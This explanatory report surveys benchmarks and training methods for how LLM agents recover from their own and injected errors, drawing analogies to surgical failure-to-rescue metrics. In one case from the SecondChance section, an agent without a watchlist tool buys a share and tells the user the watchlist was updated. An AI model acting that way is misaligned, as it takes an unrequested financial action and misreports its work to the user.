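A tester who inserts a fault also has to decide how to tell the agent about it. Sah and colleagues found almost the same conditional recovery rate with two scaffolds (46.97% and 46.47%), but they had standardised how the scaffolds interacted with the tools.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) varied how they presented the same error to 13 open models (models that anyone can download and run) with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their first experiment used 60 short scenarios in which a tool fails. Some failures were temporary, so the agent should repeat the call; some were fixable, so it should change a value and call again; and the others were permanent, so it should stop and tell the user. The error appeared either in the tool's reply, where agents normally see it, or in a note added to the user's message, with the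 failed call deleted from the history. The researchers also tested each version with and without a sentence explaining what to do next.

When a temporary error appeared in the tool's reply without guidance, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Moving the error into the note made the same five act correctly almost every time. But without guidance, the move also made two models worse at stopping after a permanent error.

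The largest effect appeared in a later experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. When the tool's reply reported a permanent error, the model stopped calling the tool in 95% of cases. When Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call and added a note to the user's earlier message, the model stopped in only 2% of cases, even though the note said that retrying would not help. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. The same model would therefore score 2% or 100% on a test of whether it stops after a permanent error, depending on which of the last two formats the test used.

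Most models were less sensitive than this. The average difference between the two kinds of note almost disappeared when the two most sensitive models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, were excluded. The experiments didn't include the leading commercial models, which may handle unusual formats better.

Delivery also affected whether agents finished tasks on at least one public test, ToolMaze, which inserts tool failures into longer tasks. Adding the note in a new message raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Qwen3-8B's success rate on temporary faults rose from 3% to 43%. On another test, Loud/Quiet, the note made no measurable difference. The note also told the model whether to retry, so the ToolMaze gains don't come from the message's position alone. Still, they are large enough that testers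 who compare agents should use the same error-message format for every agent and publish it. Otherwise, an apparent difference between two models may come from their scaffolds.

### Scoring the repair instead of the result

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) scores the repair itself, whereas UndoBench and ToolMaze score how a task ends. Its 10,626 cases, some with real errors and some with inserted ones, involve an agent that runs several tool calls in parallel. The agent receives a plan and the latest results, either of which may contain an error. It must explain what went wrong and write a corrected plan. An AI judge then scores most aspects of the plan's structure, the diagnosis and the changes.

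Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 69.23 out of 100 when the error was recent and 66.85 when errors had spread over several rounds. The weakest models averaged around 40. But when the researchers carried out the corrected plans, all the models completed 89% to 95% of the tasks, so completion rates barely distinguished good repairs from poor ones.

The models did worst on the quality of their changes, where they lost points for altering parts of the plan that already worked or taking more rounds than necessary. Claude's score of 69 therefore does not mean that it failed to repair 31% of the errors. ParaRecover is more useful for measuring how precisely an agent repairs a plan than for measuring whether it recovers at all. The judge gave the same mark as human annotators about 81% of the time, and all the tools were simulated.

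### Restoring real errors

Inserted faults are usually easy to notice because they produce a timeout or an error message, but an agent's own error often produces neither. If an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, for example, the system reports success. *SecondChance* tests recovery from errors like this one.

To find them, the researchers had ten open models attempt 487 tasks in three existing test environments. In τ²-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer of a phone company or bank. In BFCL, it carries out a series of scripted requests, and in AppWorld it works across personal apps, including one for payments. A program then replayed all 4,568 runs, including the successful ones, and flagged every change to stored data that differed from the reference solution. This produced 1,886 possible errors.

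The researchers chose among these by a fixed rule that balanced the environments, the kinds of error and the sizes of the models that had made them. The rule did not use information about whether agents later recovered. An AI model then picked out doubtful cases for individual review. This left 129 saved states, each taken right after an error: 38 from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld. As far as the program could detect, each state contained exactly one unrepaired error.

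Only 27 of the 129 were reviewed individually, so a few of the others may be unusual but valid ways of doing the task. The program also finds only errors that change stored data, so it would miss an agent giving a customer wrong information.

Before testing any agent, the researchers tried to establish whether each error could be fixed at all:

- For 57 errors, they found a fix and ran it successfully.
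- For 15, they proved from the environment's code that no available action could fix the error.
- For the remaining 57, they could do neither.

These labels distinguish an agent that missed a fix from one that had no fix available. But a repair counts as "impossible" here whenever it can't be exact. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the watchlist was updated. The trading service can cancel an order but not erase it, so an exact repair is impossible, even though most users would probably be satisfied with the cancellation.

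### Four levels of help

Twelve models continued from the saved states, with four levels of help:

- **None.** The agent sees only the ordinary history.
- **Notice.** One sentence is added: "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake."
- **Location.** The notice also identifies the action.
- **Repair plan.** The agent also gets a description of what the error changed, a tested way to undo it where one exists, and advice on when to involve the user.

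The researchers recorded separately whether the error was corrected at the end of the run, whether data that should have stayed the same (the *protected state*) was intact, and whether the agent passed the environment's original test for the task. A complete recovery requires all three. In τ²-bench, the agent must also meet the customer's request, follow company policy and tell the customer about the error. The researchers also counted the calls, tokens and money the agent used.

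The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model corrected the error, then the percentage with a complete recovery.

| Model | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 21 / 16 | 21 / 15 | 27 / 16 | 43 / 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 16 / 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 / 1 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 12 / 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 5 |
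| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 14 / 3 |
| All 12 models | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 11 / 5 |

GPT-6.1-Sol was clearly the best at recovering. It and GPT-5.4-mini did not run in AppWorld, where recovery was rarest, but this explains little of GPT-6.1-Sol's lead. Counting only the two environments that all 12 models attempted raises Gemma's rate of complete recovery to only about 4% without help and 14% with a plan.

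The 16% recovery rate makes GPT-6.1-Sol look worse than it was, because about half of its 75 states had no known fix. All 12 of its unaided recoveries came from the 37 states that had one, so it recovered from about 32% of the errors that were definitely fixable. With a repair plan, it recovered from 54% of those errors. The sample is small, with one run per state. GPT-6.1-Sol was using low reasoning effort, and several of the open models had reasoning switched off or turned down. More reasoning might well have helped, since the reasoning models in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues were not misled by earlier mistakes.

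### Why did a notice help so little?

Telling most models that they had made an error made almost no difference to recovery, even when the exact action was pointed out. This suggests that failing to notice errors isn't the main reason these models don't recover. GPT-6.1-Sol was a partial exception. In τ²-bench, its complete recoveries rose from 21% with no help to 24% with a notice of the error, 29% with its location and 34% with a plan. But in BFCL they fell from four to two and then one, before rising to seven with a plan, so the notice and location produced no net gain overall.

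One possible reason is that the notice identifies a mistake but includes no instruction to fix it, so an agent in the middle of a conversation may carry on with the latest request. The repair plan does include instructions. Another possibility is that the agents didn't know how to make the repair. This would match the grid experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, in which giving the correct value helped more than identifying the wrong one.

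Another experiment suggests that carrying out the repair was a large part of the difficulty. Ten open models continued from 18 of the BFCL states under two further conditions. In the first, the models received the exact calls that would fix the error. This raised correction by 14.4 percentage points compared with the ordinary repair plan, but complete recovery rose by only 3.3 points, which could be chance. In the second, the test software made those calls before the model took over, and task success was 44.4 points higher than when the models continued from the error without help.

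By the published counts, the models finished about 45% of the tasks when the software had fixed the error, but recovered completely in at most about 18% of runs when they had to enter the fix themselves. So the models could do many of these tasks, and failed because of the error. This is good evidence that recovery requires more than competence at the task, although it covers only 18 states and fairly weak models. In 20 of the 180 runs, the model undid the software's repair at least once.

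### Success without recovery, and recovery without success

In AppWorld, agents passed the task's original test in 84 runs. In 40 of these, the error was still there at the end, including cases where a duplicate payment had gone through. Only the other 44 were complete recoveries, so counting every task success as a recovery would nearly double the true number.

The gap was even wider for GPT-5.5 in a smaller study, where it continued three times from each of 18 τ²-bench states with a known fix. Without help, it passed the task's test in 36 of the 54 runs but corrected the error in none. With a repair plan, it corrected the error in 29 runs and recovered completely in 21. GPT-6.1-Sol corrected the error in 27 of its 54 unaided runs, so the two models differ sharply in error correction, which task success largely fails to measure.

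With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors in τ²-bench but never completed the customer's request.

The researchers separately measured calls per complete recovery, so that a model wouldn't look efficient because it gave up early. For the τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, they counted all the calls a model made with a repair plan, including those in failed runs. GPT-6.1-Sol used 21 calls per recovery and Gemma-4-31B used 27. Llama-3.3-70B's typical run was only nine calls long, but it used 415 calls per recovery because nearly all of its runs failed.

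### Which design gives the better comparison?

Tests that restore errors compare agents more fairly. Every model in *SecondChance* starts from the same error, so a difference in recovery can't come from one model having made easier mistakes. CUA-Recovery restores real errors in a similar way, but on desktop tasks that don't involve a user. UndoBench gives every agent the same faults but scores each agent only on the workflows it can complete, so agents may be scored on different workflows.

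This makes the comparison fair, but it means that most agents inherit another model's mistake. The ten open models made all 129 errors, so GPT-6.1-Sol never had to repair one of its own, which might have been subtler. On the other hand, it may have had trouble continuing from a history full of steps it would not have taken. The open models sometimes received their own errors, so comparing those runs with the rest in the public data would help show how much the source of the error matters.

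Following agents through ordinary runs avoids the problem. When Duan and colleagues did this, their three agents repaired 44% to 64% of their errors on the desktop tasks where all three had made some. On a broader set of shared tasks, the median repair took two steps. The repair rates are far above 16%, but they include small slips such as typing into the wrong field, whereas every error in *SecondChance* changed stored data and many came with a message that the action had succeeded. So the difference is no reason to think that restoring a saved state makes recovery harder.

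Inserted faults take less work to produce. A tester can reuse the same fault on any number of agents, though each agent has to attempt the task twice. The real errors took thousands of runs to collect, and the researchers had to write code to restore each environment exactly. But running the tests for the main study and its repeats cost only about $190 in fees for commercial models and simulated customers, not counting the researchers' own hardware.

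The two designs could also be combined. For each restored error, a tester could run the agent once from the error and once from the same state with the error already fixed. The score would be:

recovery rate = states where the agent recovers completely ÷ states where it finishes the task once the error is fixed

This score applies UndoBench's formula to real errors, using the repaired state in place of the clean attempt. The denominator excludes states from which the agent could not have finished even after the error was repaired. Comparing agents only on states from which they can all finish would keep the comparison fair. Most of the necessary data already exists for ten open models on the 18 BFCL states, but nobody has published such a score for a leading model.

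### Which models are still untested?

Neither UndoBench nor *SecondChance* has published results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. *SecondChance* includes no Claude or Gemini models, and its newest model is GPT-6.1-Sol. UndoBench has tested Gemini 3.8 Flash but no Anthropic or OpenAI models. The Claude and Gemini models in ParaRecover date from early 2026.

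OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, fill a small part of this gap. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training agents to undo their own changes after long runs while leaving simulated users' work alone. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking on tests of this skill. An agent must be able to undo the right changes to recover, but GPT-5.5's results on τ²-bench suggest that it often won't undo them unless someone tells it how.

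The test of destructive actions in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures error avoidance rather than recovery. Testers deliberately place a user's changes in the agent's way, and the agent has to complete a task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, and both models scored 0.44 for avoiding overwrites while also completing the task correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data. A low rate of destructive actions is valuable, but it doesn't show what an agent will do after it has deleted the wrong file.

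## When does a recovery score mislead?

A recovery rate can mislead because it covers only the errors that someone counted, and two agents rarely make the same errors. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. Agent A makes 60 trivial errors and 40 serious ones, and repairs 75 of the 100. Agent B makes 40 serious errors and repairs 20. A has the higher recovery rate, 75% against 50%, but leaves 25 errors unrepaired, while B leaves 20.

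A's lead may come entirely from errors that B never made. If A repaired all 60 trivial errors, it repaired only 15 of the 40 serious ones, or 37.5%. But the same totals would also result if A had repaired every serious error and left 25 trivial ones unrepaired.

The rate can also fall when an agent learns to avoid easy errors. If A repaired every trivial error and then stopped making them, its recovery rate would drop from 75% to 37.5%, with the same 25 serious errors left unrepaired.

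Surgical researchers have long argued about this problem, because failure to rescue is also a share of recorded events.

### Which complications count?

Some hospitals record complications more carefully than others, so a low complication rate may only mean that a hospital keeps poor records. AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of a US government health agency, presents this as a reason to measure failure to rescue. Once a complication is on record, poor record-keeping is less likely to distort a measure of how the hospital responded to it.

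But recorded complications also form the denominator of the failure-to-rescue rate, so a hospital that records more mild ones will look better at rescue. In the English bowel-surgery audit, Peacock and colleagues found that 9.6% of patients with a wound infection died, compared with 39.5% of those with sepsis. If a hospital has 100 sepsis patients and 40 die, its rate is 40%. If it starts recording wound infections too and finds another 100 patients, 10 of whom die, its rate falls to 25%, although no patient's outcome has changed.

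Finding more mild complications lowers a hospital's failure-to-rescue rate even if its care is no better, which weakens one argument for the measure. Schwappach and colleagues suggest that complication rates partly reflect how hard a hospital looks for complications, and that failure to rescue may be a better guide to performance. They cite a US study in which hospitals that reported following safety practices more closely detected more complications but had lower failure-to-rescue rates. Those hospitals may well have given better care, but detecting more mild complications would also have lowered their rates.

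Researchers don't agree on which complications to include. *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* (Varrella, Benzoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 131 different complications in the definitions used by 295 studies.

A short list of serious complications avoids the dilution but misses many deaths. The National Quality Forum's *Failure to Rescue 30-Day Mortality (risk adjusted)*, which specifies the measure Silber introduced in 1992, compares three lists on the same Medicare patients. Silber's long list captured 46.8% of all patients and 95% of those who died. Two lists of six or seven serious complications captured about 10% of all patients, but only 51% and 58.5% of those who died. The share of deaths that a list captures also varies between hospitals. In the Swiss study, the five listed complications preceded 55.1% of surgical deaths overall, but between 31.1% and 88.9%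 at individual hospitals.

Testers of agents face the same choice. Someone who reads every step of A's runs would find all 100 errors and score A's recovery at 75%. A program that checks only for wrong changes to stored data, like the one used in *SecondChance*, might find only the 40 serious errors and score A's recovery at 37.5%. Either method can be reasonable, as long as the tester uses the same one for both agents.

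### Failures with no recorded error

In the English audit, 172 of the 1,029 patients who died had no recorded complication. Peacock and colleagues suggest that these deaths may have been unavoidable, in which case leaving them out makes failure to rescue a better measure of preventable death. The other explanation they give is that the patients had complications that nobody recorded clearly. Counting all 172 as failed rescues would raise the rate from 24.3% (857 of 3,533) to 27.8% (1,029 of 3,705).

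Silber's measure counts all deaths without a recorded complication. Patients rarely die after planned surgery unless something goes wrong, so such a death probably means that the hospital missed a complication or didn't record it. Counting these deaths also stops hospitals from improving their rates by leaving out the complications of patients who died.

Holena, Kaufman and colleagues, in *A Metric of Our Own*, object that injured patients often die of the injury itself. In their study of 89,780 patients at Pennsylvania trauma centres, only 1,080 of the 3,889 deaths followed a recorded complication. They calculated the failure-to-rescue rate in three ways. To test reliability, they randomly split each centre's patients into two halves, ranked the centres on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed (1 means perfect agreement).

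| Treatment of deaths with no recorded complication | Failure to rescue | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 11.2% | 0.27 |
| Count them all | 31.3% | 0.69 |
| Count them unless the predicted risk of death was above 50% | 21.4% | 0.59 |

Holena and colleagues recommend the third method. Counting every death gave the most consistent ranking, but a ranking can be consistent because it reflects how badly injured each centre's patients are. In general surgery, counting every death also makes the measure hard to distinguish from the plain death rate. By the National Quality Forum's figures, the two measures would rank a random pair of hospitals the same way about 91% of the time.

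An agent's run can also fail with no recorded error. Suppose this happened in 10 of B's runs, on top of its 20 unrepaired errors. Under Silber's rule, those 10 failures would count as unrepaired errors, and B's recovery rate would fall from 50% (20 of 40) to 40% (20 of 50). But some of those 10 tasks may have been impossible or beyond B's ability. Testers could adapt the trauma rule by leaving out failures on tasks that most agents fail. They can also reread the full record of each run to look for a missed error, which hospital billing data don't allow.

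### More errors are not a harder test

One argument for failure to rescue does not carry over to agents. In the National Quality Forum's specification, a patient chooses between two hospitals with the same death rate, one of which has more complications. If complications depend mainly on how ill the patients are, the hospital with more complications may be the better choice, because it achieved the same death rate with sicker patients.

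When two agents attempt the same tasks, harder tasks can't explain why one makes more errors. If that agent repairs enough of them to leave the same number unrepaired as the other, it can have a higher recovery rate, even though it has done extra work and its errors may have done harm before it fixed them. The number of unrepaired errors per task is therefore a better main figure for comparing agents than the recovery rate.

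### Cases that drop out of the count

A hospital's rate can also change if a patient is left out of the count after a complication. *Voting Draft Report* (Streeter and Skipper, 2016) describes a dispute over the US government's version of the measure, which leaves out patients whom a hospital transfers. A review committee feared that hospitals could improve their scores by transferring patients who were getting worse. The government agency replied with data showing that including these patients would have little effect, and the committee withdrew its objection.

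The agency also defended counting complications that patients already had on arrival. It argued that the measure was meant to reward treatment, and that excluding these complications would encourage hospitals to shift the blame for them. Medicare has since replaced the measure with one that covers deaths after a *hospital-acquired* complication, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital IQR Program* (2024).

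An agent's equivalent of a transfer is handing the task to a person. If B hands over 10 of the 20 tasks in which it can't repair its error, and the tester drops those runs, B's recovery rate rises from 50% (20 of 40) to 67% (20 of 30). Handing over may have been the right decision, but the tester should still report those runs.

### Too few errors to judge

Many hospitals have too few patients with complications to give a reliable rate. Only 61 of the 143 Swiss hospitals had at least 100 patients with a listed complication in five years. Even among those 61, only 32 kept the same classification (better than expected, as expected, or worse) under all three statistical models that Schwappach and colleagues tried.

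*Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* calculates how high a hospital's failure-to-rescue rate must be before it stands out from chance. For removal of the head of the pancreas, the benchmark was 7.5%, but a hospital with the required minimum of 20 operations, measured over two years, would need a rate above 22.9% to stand out. In New South Wales, Ou and colleagues found average rates of 1.7% in the best fifth of the smallest hospitals and 21.8% in the worst fifth, compared with 8.7% and 21.2% among the largest hospitals. Small numbers probably explain part of the wider range among the smallest hospitals.

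Recovery is also hard to measure in good agents, because they make few errors. B repaired 20 of its 40 errors, which is compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%. If B improved until it made only four errors in 1,000 tasks, those four would be too few to tell us much about how well it recovers.

In the example, the misleading comparison is also the one that looks statistically convincing. If errors are independent, chance is unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one between recovery rates of 75% and 50%, but it could easily produce the gap between 25 and 20 unrepaired errors. At the same rates, each agent would have to attempt about 7,000 tasks before the difference in unrepaired errors stood out clearly.

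### Luck, extra tries and false alarms

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* found that some runs recover without any repair. Suppose 10 of B's 40 errors would have resolved on their own. Then B repaired only 10 of the 30 that needed it, or 33%. Where the environment allows it, a tester can check whether an error needed repair by replaying the run without the attempted repair.

Extra tries also raise the score, but a user whose agent has sent money to the wrong person may get only one try. *CUA-Recovery* counts a case as solved if any of three tries succeeds. Under that rule, an agent with a 50% chance of repairing an error on each independent try will score 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). GPT-5.5's best result in *CUA-Recovery*, 25.5%, could therefore reflect an average success rate per try as low as 8.5%, if each solved case succeeded on only one of its three tries.

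UndoBench scores recovery only on tasks the agent also completed when there was no fault, so the score leaves out any damage the agent does on tasks it can't complete. On one storage workflow, the two Llama models never succeeded even when there was no fault, so they have no recovery rate for it. Yet under one recovery method, 36 of their 80 attempts with a fault left a duplicated effect. Sah and colleagues count these cases in a separate rate of duplicate effects, which covers every attempt.

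A test that starts every run from an error can also mislead, because an agent that always reports a mistake will appear to notice every one. In ordinary work, most tasks contain no error, so even occasional false alarms add up. Suppose B's 40 errors fall in 40 different tasks, and it wrongly flags a mistake in 5% of the other 960. It then raises 48 false alarms, more than its number of real errors. If it damages correct work in 12 of those 48 tasks, it ends with 32 errors instead of 20, which is worse than A's 25 if A raises no false alarms. Some models in *SecondChance* did undo correct work when they reversed the software's own repair.

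### Comparing errors of different difficulty

Severity and difficulty are not the same. A payment to the wrong person is serious but may take one click to cancel, while a minor formatting error may be hard to trace. A tester can control for difficulty by giving every agent the same errors, or by sorting errors into categories and giving each category the same weight for every agent:

adjusted recovery rate = Σ wₖrₖ

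Here rₖ is the agent's recovery rate in category k, and wₖ is that category's share of a fixed reference set. Streeter and Skipper report that the US agency, in a related change to its hospital measure, began adjusting for whether a complication was mild or severe. A blood clot in the lung, for example, counts as more severe than one in a deep vein.

Reweighting works only for categories in which both agents made errors. If A repaired all its trivial errors, it repaired 37.5% of its serious ones, and weighting the two categories equally would give it a score of about 69%. B made no trivial errors, so its repair rate for them is unknown and it can't be scored the same way. The fair comparison covers only serious errors, of which B repaired 50% and A 37.5%.

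### What to report

Testers can avoid most of these problems by reporting six things, using the same tasks and the same definition of an error for every agent:

1. Errors per task at each level of severity. Testers should set the levels before they see any runs, for example by how much an error would cost the user if it stayed.
2. The recovery rate at each level of severity, based on the first try, with handed-over tasks shown separately.
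3. Unrepaired errors per task, over all tasks, including any new damage from attempted repairs.
4. False alarms per task, and how often the agent then damages correct work.
5. The cost per repair, which is everything the agent spent on repair attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of errors it repaired.
6. A range of uncertainty for each figure, calculated by resampling whole tasks.

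The last point matters because repeated attempts at one task tend to turn out alike. In UndoBench, labelling each request so that services could recognise repeats raised the conditional recovery rate by 10.7 points, from 42.77% to 53.49%. If all 802 scored pairs for each method had been independent, the 95% interval for that gain would have been roughly 6 to 16 points. Sah and colleagues resampled whole workflows instead and got an interval of 0 to 24 points.

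## Can recovery be trained, and does it need training of its own?

Agents can learn to recover better, and they learn more from examples of recovery than from the same amount of flawless work. In the best controlled comparison so far, training on recovery examples raised the share of errors that a model noticed from 19.9% to 35.2%, while training on flawless examples raised it only to 23.6%. The trained model still completed very few tasks after an error. Nearly all the evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones, and findings conflict on whether ordinary reinforcement learning already teaches recovery.

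### Why flawless examples may not teach repair

The simplest way to train an agent is by imitation. Developers collect runs in which an expert (a person or a stronger model) does the task correctly, and train the agent to predict the expert's next action at each step. During this training, the agent never sees the states that its own errors create. If it later opens the wrong file, none of its examples show what to do next, because the expert never opened that file.

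Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and the agent has a chance ε of departing from the expert at each step while it is still in situations the expert would have reached. In the worst case, it gets every step wrong from its first departure onwards. Adding up the possible losses gives:

expected wrong steps ≤ εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1) ÷ 2

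This limit grows with the square of the task's length. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is 0.055 wrong steps for a 10-step task and about 5 for a 100-step task, roughly 90 times as many.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, a remedy that trains on the states the learner itself reaches. The learner attempts the task, and an expert says what it should have done in each situation. The researchers add these answers to the training data, train again, and repeat. The limit becomes roughly uεT, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most damage one wrong step can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on errors being repairable. If the expert can always put things right within a few steps, u is small and the damage grows only in proportion to T, but if one wrong step can ruin the whole task, u can be as large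 as T and the limit again grows with the square of T.

These are worst-case limits, and language models have a head start because they have read plenty of text in which people make and fix mistakes. But training for agent work can weaken that knowledge. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) showed models the phone screens before and after an action and asked whether the action had achieved its stated purpose. A general model, InternVL2.5-8B, recognised 51.1% of the failed actions. After further training on ordinary screen-reading exercises, such as locating buttons and describing screens, it recognised only 21.6%. Its accuracy at confirming successful actions rose from 74.5% to 94.4%, so the training had mostly made it more inclined to answer yes. Adding exercises on checking and undoing actions brought the two figures to 93.5% and 81.6%.

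Training on successful runs can also raise task success without doing much for recovery. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on tasks with inserted tool faults. Training Qwen-2.5-14B on a large collection of successful tool-use runs raised its task success from 37.5% to 60.4%, but its recovery rate fell from 37.7% to 33.5%. The recovery rates of two other models rose by 1.5 and 9 percentage points, but Llama-3.1-8B's more than doubled, from 21.8% to 49.2%. Flawless examples can therefore teach some recovery, at least from faults that come with an error message.

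### How ReRail builds its examples

Hu and colleagues created ReRail, the method that produced both the test cases in CUA-Recovery and a separate set of training examples. For training, it works in six steps:

1. Build long tasks with known answers. ReRail joins short office tasks so that the result of one feeds into the next, runs the combined task on a fresh copy of the desktop, and records the correct value at every step.
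2. Collect runs that fail an automatic check.
3. Locate each root cause by comparing the run with the recorded values, then prepare the faulty states in the same way as for the test cases.
4. Continue with hints. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model that will later receive the training, takes over with a hint that identifies the wrong step. If eight tries fail, the hint also gives the evidence that contradicts that step. After eight more failures, it lists the affected data too. If the model still fails, a teacher model gets one try with the fullest hint.
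5. Keep the first continuation that passes the final check. If none passes, discard the state.
6. Remove the hint, along with anything in the continuation that came from it.

The training then minimises the following quantity, averaged over all examples:

loss = −log π(r | l, h)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the repair r, given the task instruction l and the faulty history h. Since h appears only as context, the model learns to produce the repair without learning to produce the error.

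The method produced 8,577 examples from 377 tasks. Hints matter because the model almost never found a complete repair without them. Before training, it completed only 0.2% of the test cases drawn from its own failures.

Like DAgger, ReRail starts from states that agents actually reached, but it collects them only once, so the trained model may make different errors that the examples don't cover. Some of the examples may also reflect the teacher's skill more than the model's. Hu and colleagues' cost records list 3,350 teacher attempts, so the teacher could have supplied up to 39% of the examples.

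The automatic check is imperfect too. When the researchers deliberately changed values in candidate tasks, it missed about a third of the changes. They then dropped the tasks whose checks caught fewer than half, and some of the missed changes may have been harmless, but a few of the "verified" repairs are probably incomplete.

Removing the hints could teach a model to suspect its earlier work even without evidence against it, because in every example the history contains an error and the continuation repairs it, sometimes before anything on the screen has shown a problem. The awareness score can't detect such false alarms.

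### Recovery examples against successful ones

Any extra practice on these tasks might have helped, so Hu and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on successful runs of the same training workflows, using the same number of tokens. The first three columns of results in the table are percentages from the untrained model's own failures, averaged over the six starting points. The last two are percentages from ordinary tasks that the models began from scratch. Completion counts the best of three tries.

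| Training examples | Errors noticed | Partial credit after an error | Completed after an error | MyPCBench, from scratch | Odysseys, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| Recoveries | 35.2 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

Successful runs produced about half the gain in partial credit but only a quarter of the gain in noticing errors. This is good evidence that noticing errors benefits from training of its own.

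Training on recovery examples also improved results on ordinary tasks, which is perhaps more surprising. ReRail built its workflows from MyPCBench tasks, so familiarity may explain part of the gain on that benchmark, but training on successful runs offered similar familiarity and helped much less. Recovery examples also did better than successful runs on Odysseys, which uses live websites outside the training environment. The scores don't show whether the trained agent was repairing its own errors during these tasks or had learned to make fewer of them.

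The recovery examples may have covered harder work than the successful runs, a weakness in the comparison that more tokens would not fix. Successful runs come only from workflows that some agent completed, whereas recovery examples come from runs that went wrong. Practice on harder work could be useful in itself.

When it started 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, the trained model noticed about 30% of the errors, twice as many as before training, and earned more partial credit, but it still completed none of the tasks. Even when it started immediately after the error, it completed only 4.7%, up from 1.2%. Noticing an error was only a small part of recovering from it, as in the *SecondChance* experiments, where telling models about an error rarely led to a repair.

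The trained model also completed more cases than Kimi-K3 on Kimi's own failures (16.6% against 11.6% immediately after the error), although Kimi is a much stronger agent. But the test kept only runs where Kimi had failed, and any other agent of similar ability could be expected to beat Kimi on tasks selected this way. At 20 steps after the error, Kimi was ahead, with 23.1% against 15.2%.

### Whose errors, and how many?

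Agents learn more from other agents' errors than from people's. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on several mixtures of 100,000 single steps of desktop work. They tested it on GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 cases in which an agent takes control no more than five steps after a real error.

Trained only on ordinary steps from human demonstrations, the model completed 10.4% of the cases. Replacing 10,000 of those steps with examples of people noticing and correcting their own slips raised this to 11.5%. Using 10,000 corrections of agents' errors instead raised it to 19.5%. When the ordinary steps also came from agents, the model completed 22.1%. People mostly misclick or mistype, while agents often misjudge what they have already done, so corrections of human errors prepare an agent poorly for its own. The researchers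 also produced and filtered the two kinds of correction differently, which may account for part of the gap.

Bu and colleagues found agent errors by building a tree of runs for each task. On branches that succeeded, they returned to states where the agent was likely to choose badly and let it try again, which exposed new errors. On branches that failed, they located the error, drew advice from neighbouring branches, and had an agent attempt a recovery. For the same number of runs, recovering from failed branches helped more than exploring successful ones, and doing both helped most.

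Too much recovery practice can make a model worse. When 10% of the training steps involved recovery, the model completed 21.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a standard desktop test. At 30%, it completed 14.8%, less than with no recovery steps. Bu and colleagues suggest that too many recovery steps lead to pointless reflection, and even their best models occasionally wasted steps by reflecting too much. The total stayed at 100,000 training steps, so adding recovery steps also left fewer ordinary ones.

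ReRail may not contradict this, even though all its examples were recoveries. Each example is a long continuation to the end of the task, and most of its steps are presumably ordinary work, so the share of recovery steps in ReRail's data may be quite low by Bu's way of counting.

Methods that use fewer resources build examples of recovery from existing runs. *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had a model explore many branches of a task, find the first error it could recognise in a failed run, and switch at that point to a neighbouring branch that succeeded. Agents trained on these examples scored 5.59% better across three environments than those trained with other methods. However, the successful branch starts from the state before the error, so the examples teach the agent to change course but not to undo the error's effects.

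Wu and colleagues used a similar shortcut. They took successful phone runs and rewrote the goal so that a correct action became a mistake. When the repair was to press the back button, they assumed it restored the earlier screen exactly. It often does after an agent opens the wrong menu, but not after it sends a message. ReRail avoids this assumption by carrying out every repair in the real environment.

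Adding Wu and colleagues' constructed examples to training still raised success on harder phone tasks from 14.6% to 23.6%. A further stage, in which the agent practised on live tasks and received corrections to its own errors, raised it to 34.7%. But those corrections included both the action the agent should have taken and how to repair the error, so this gain came partly from learning to avoid errors.

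Another of their tests gives clearer evidence that training can teach an agent to use its mistakes. A model had to find a button on a screen and, after a wrong guess, try again with information about where it had gone wrong. Without the reflection exercises, the model gained only 1.2 percentage points in accuracy from two informed retries, less than the 3.7 points it gained from three independent guesses. With the exercises, it gained 4.5 points from informed retries and 2.2 from independent guesses.

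### Can help at run time replace training?

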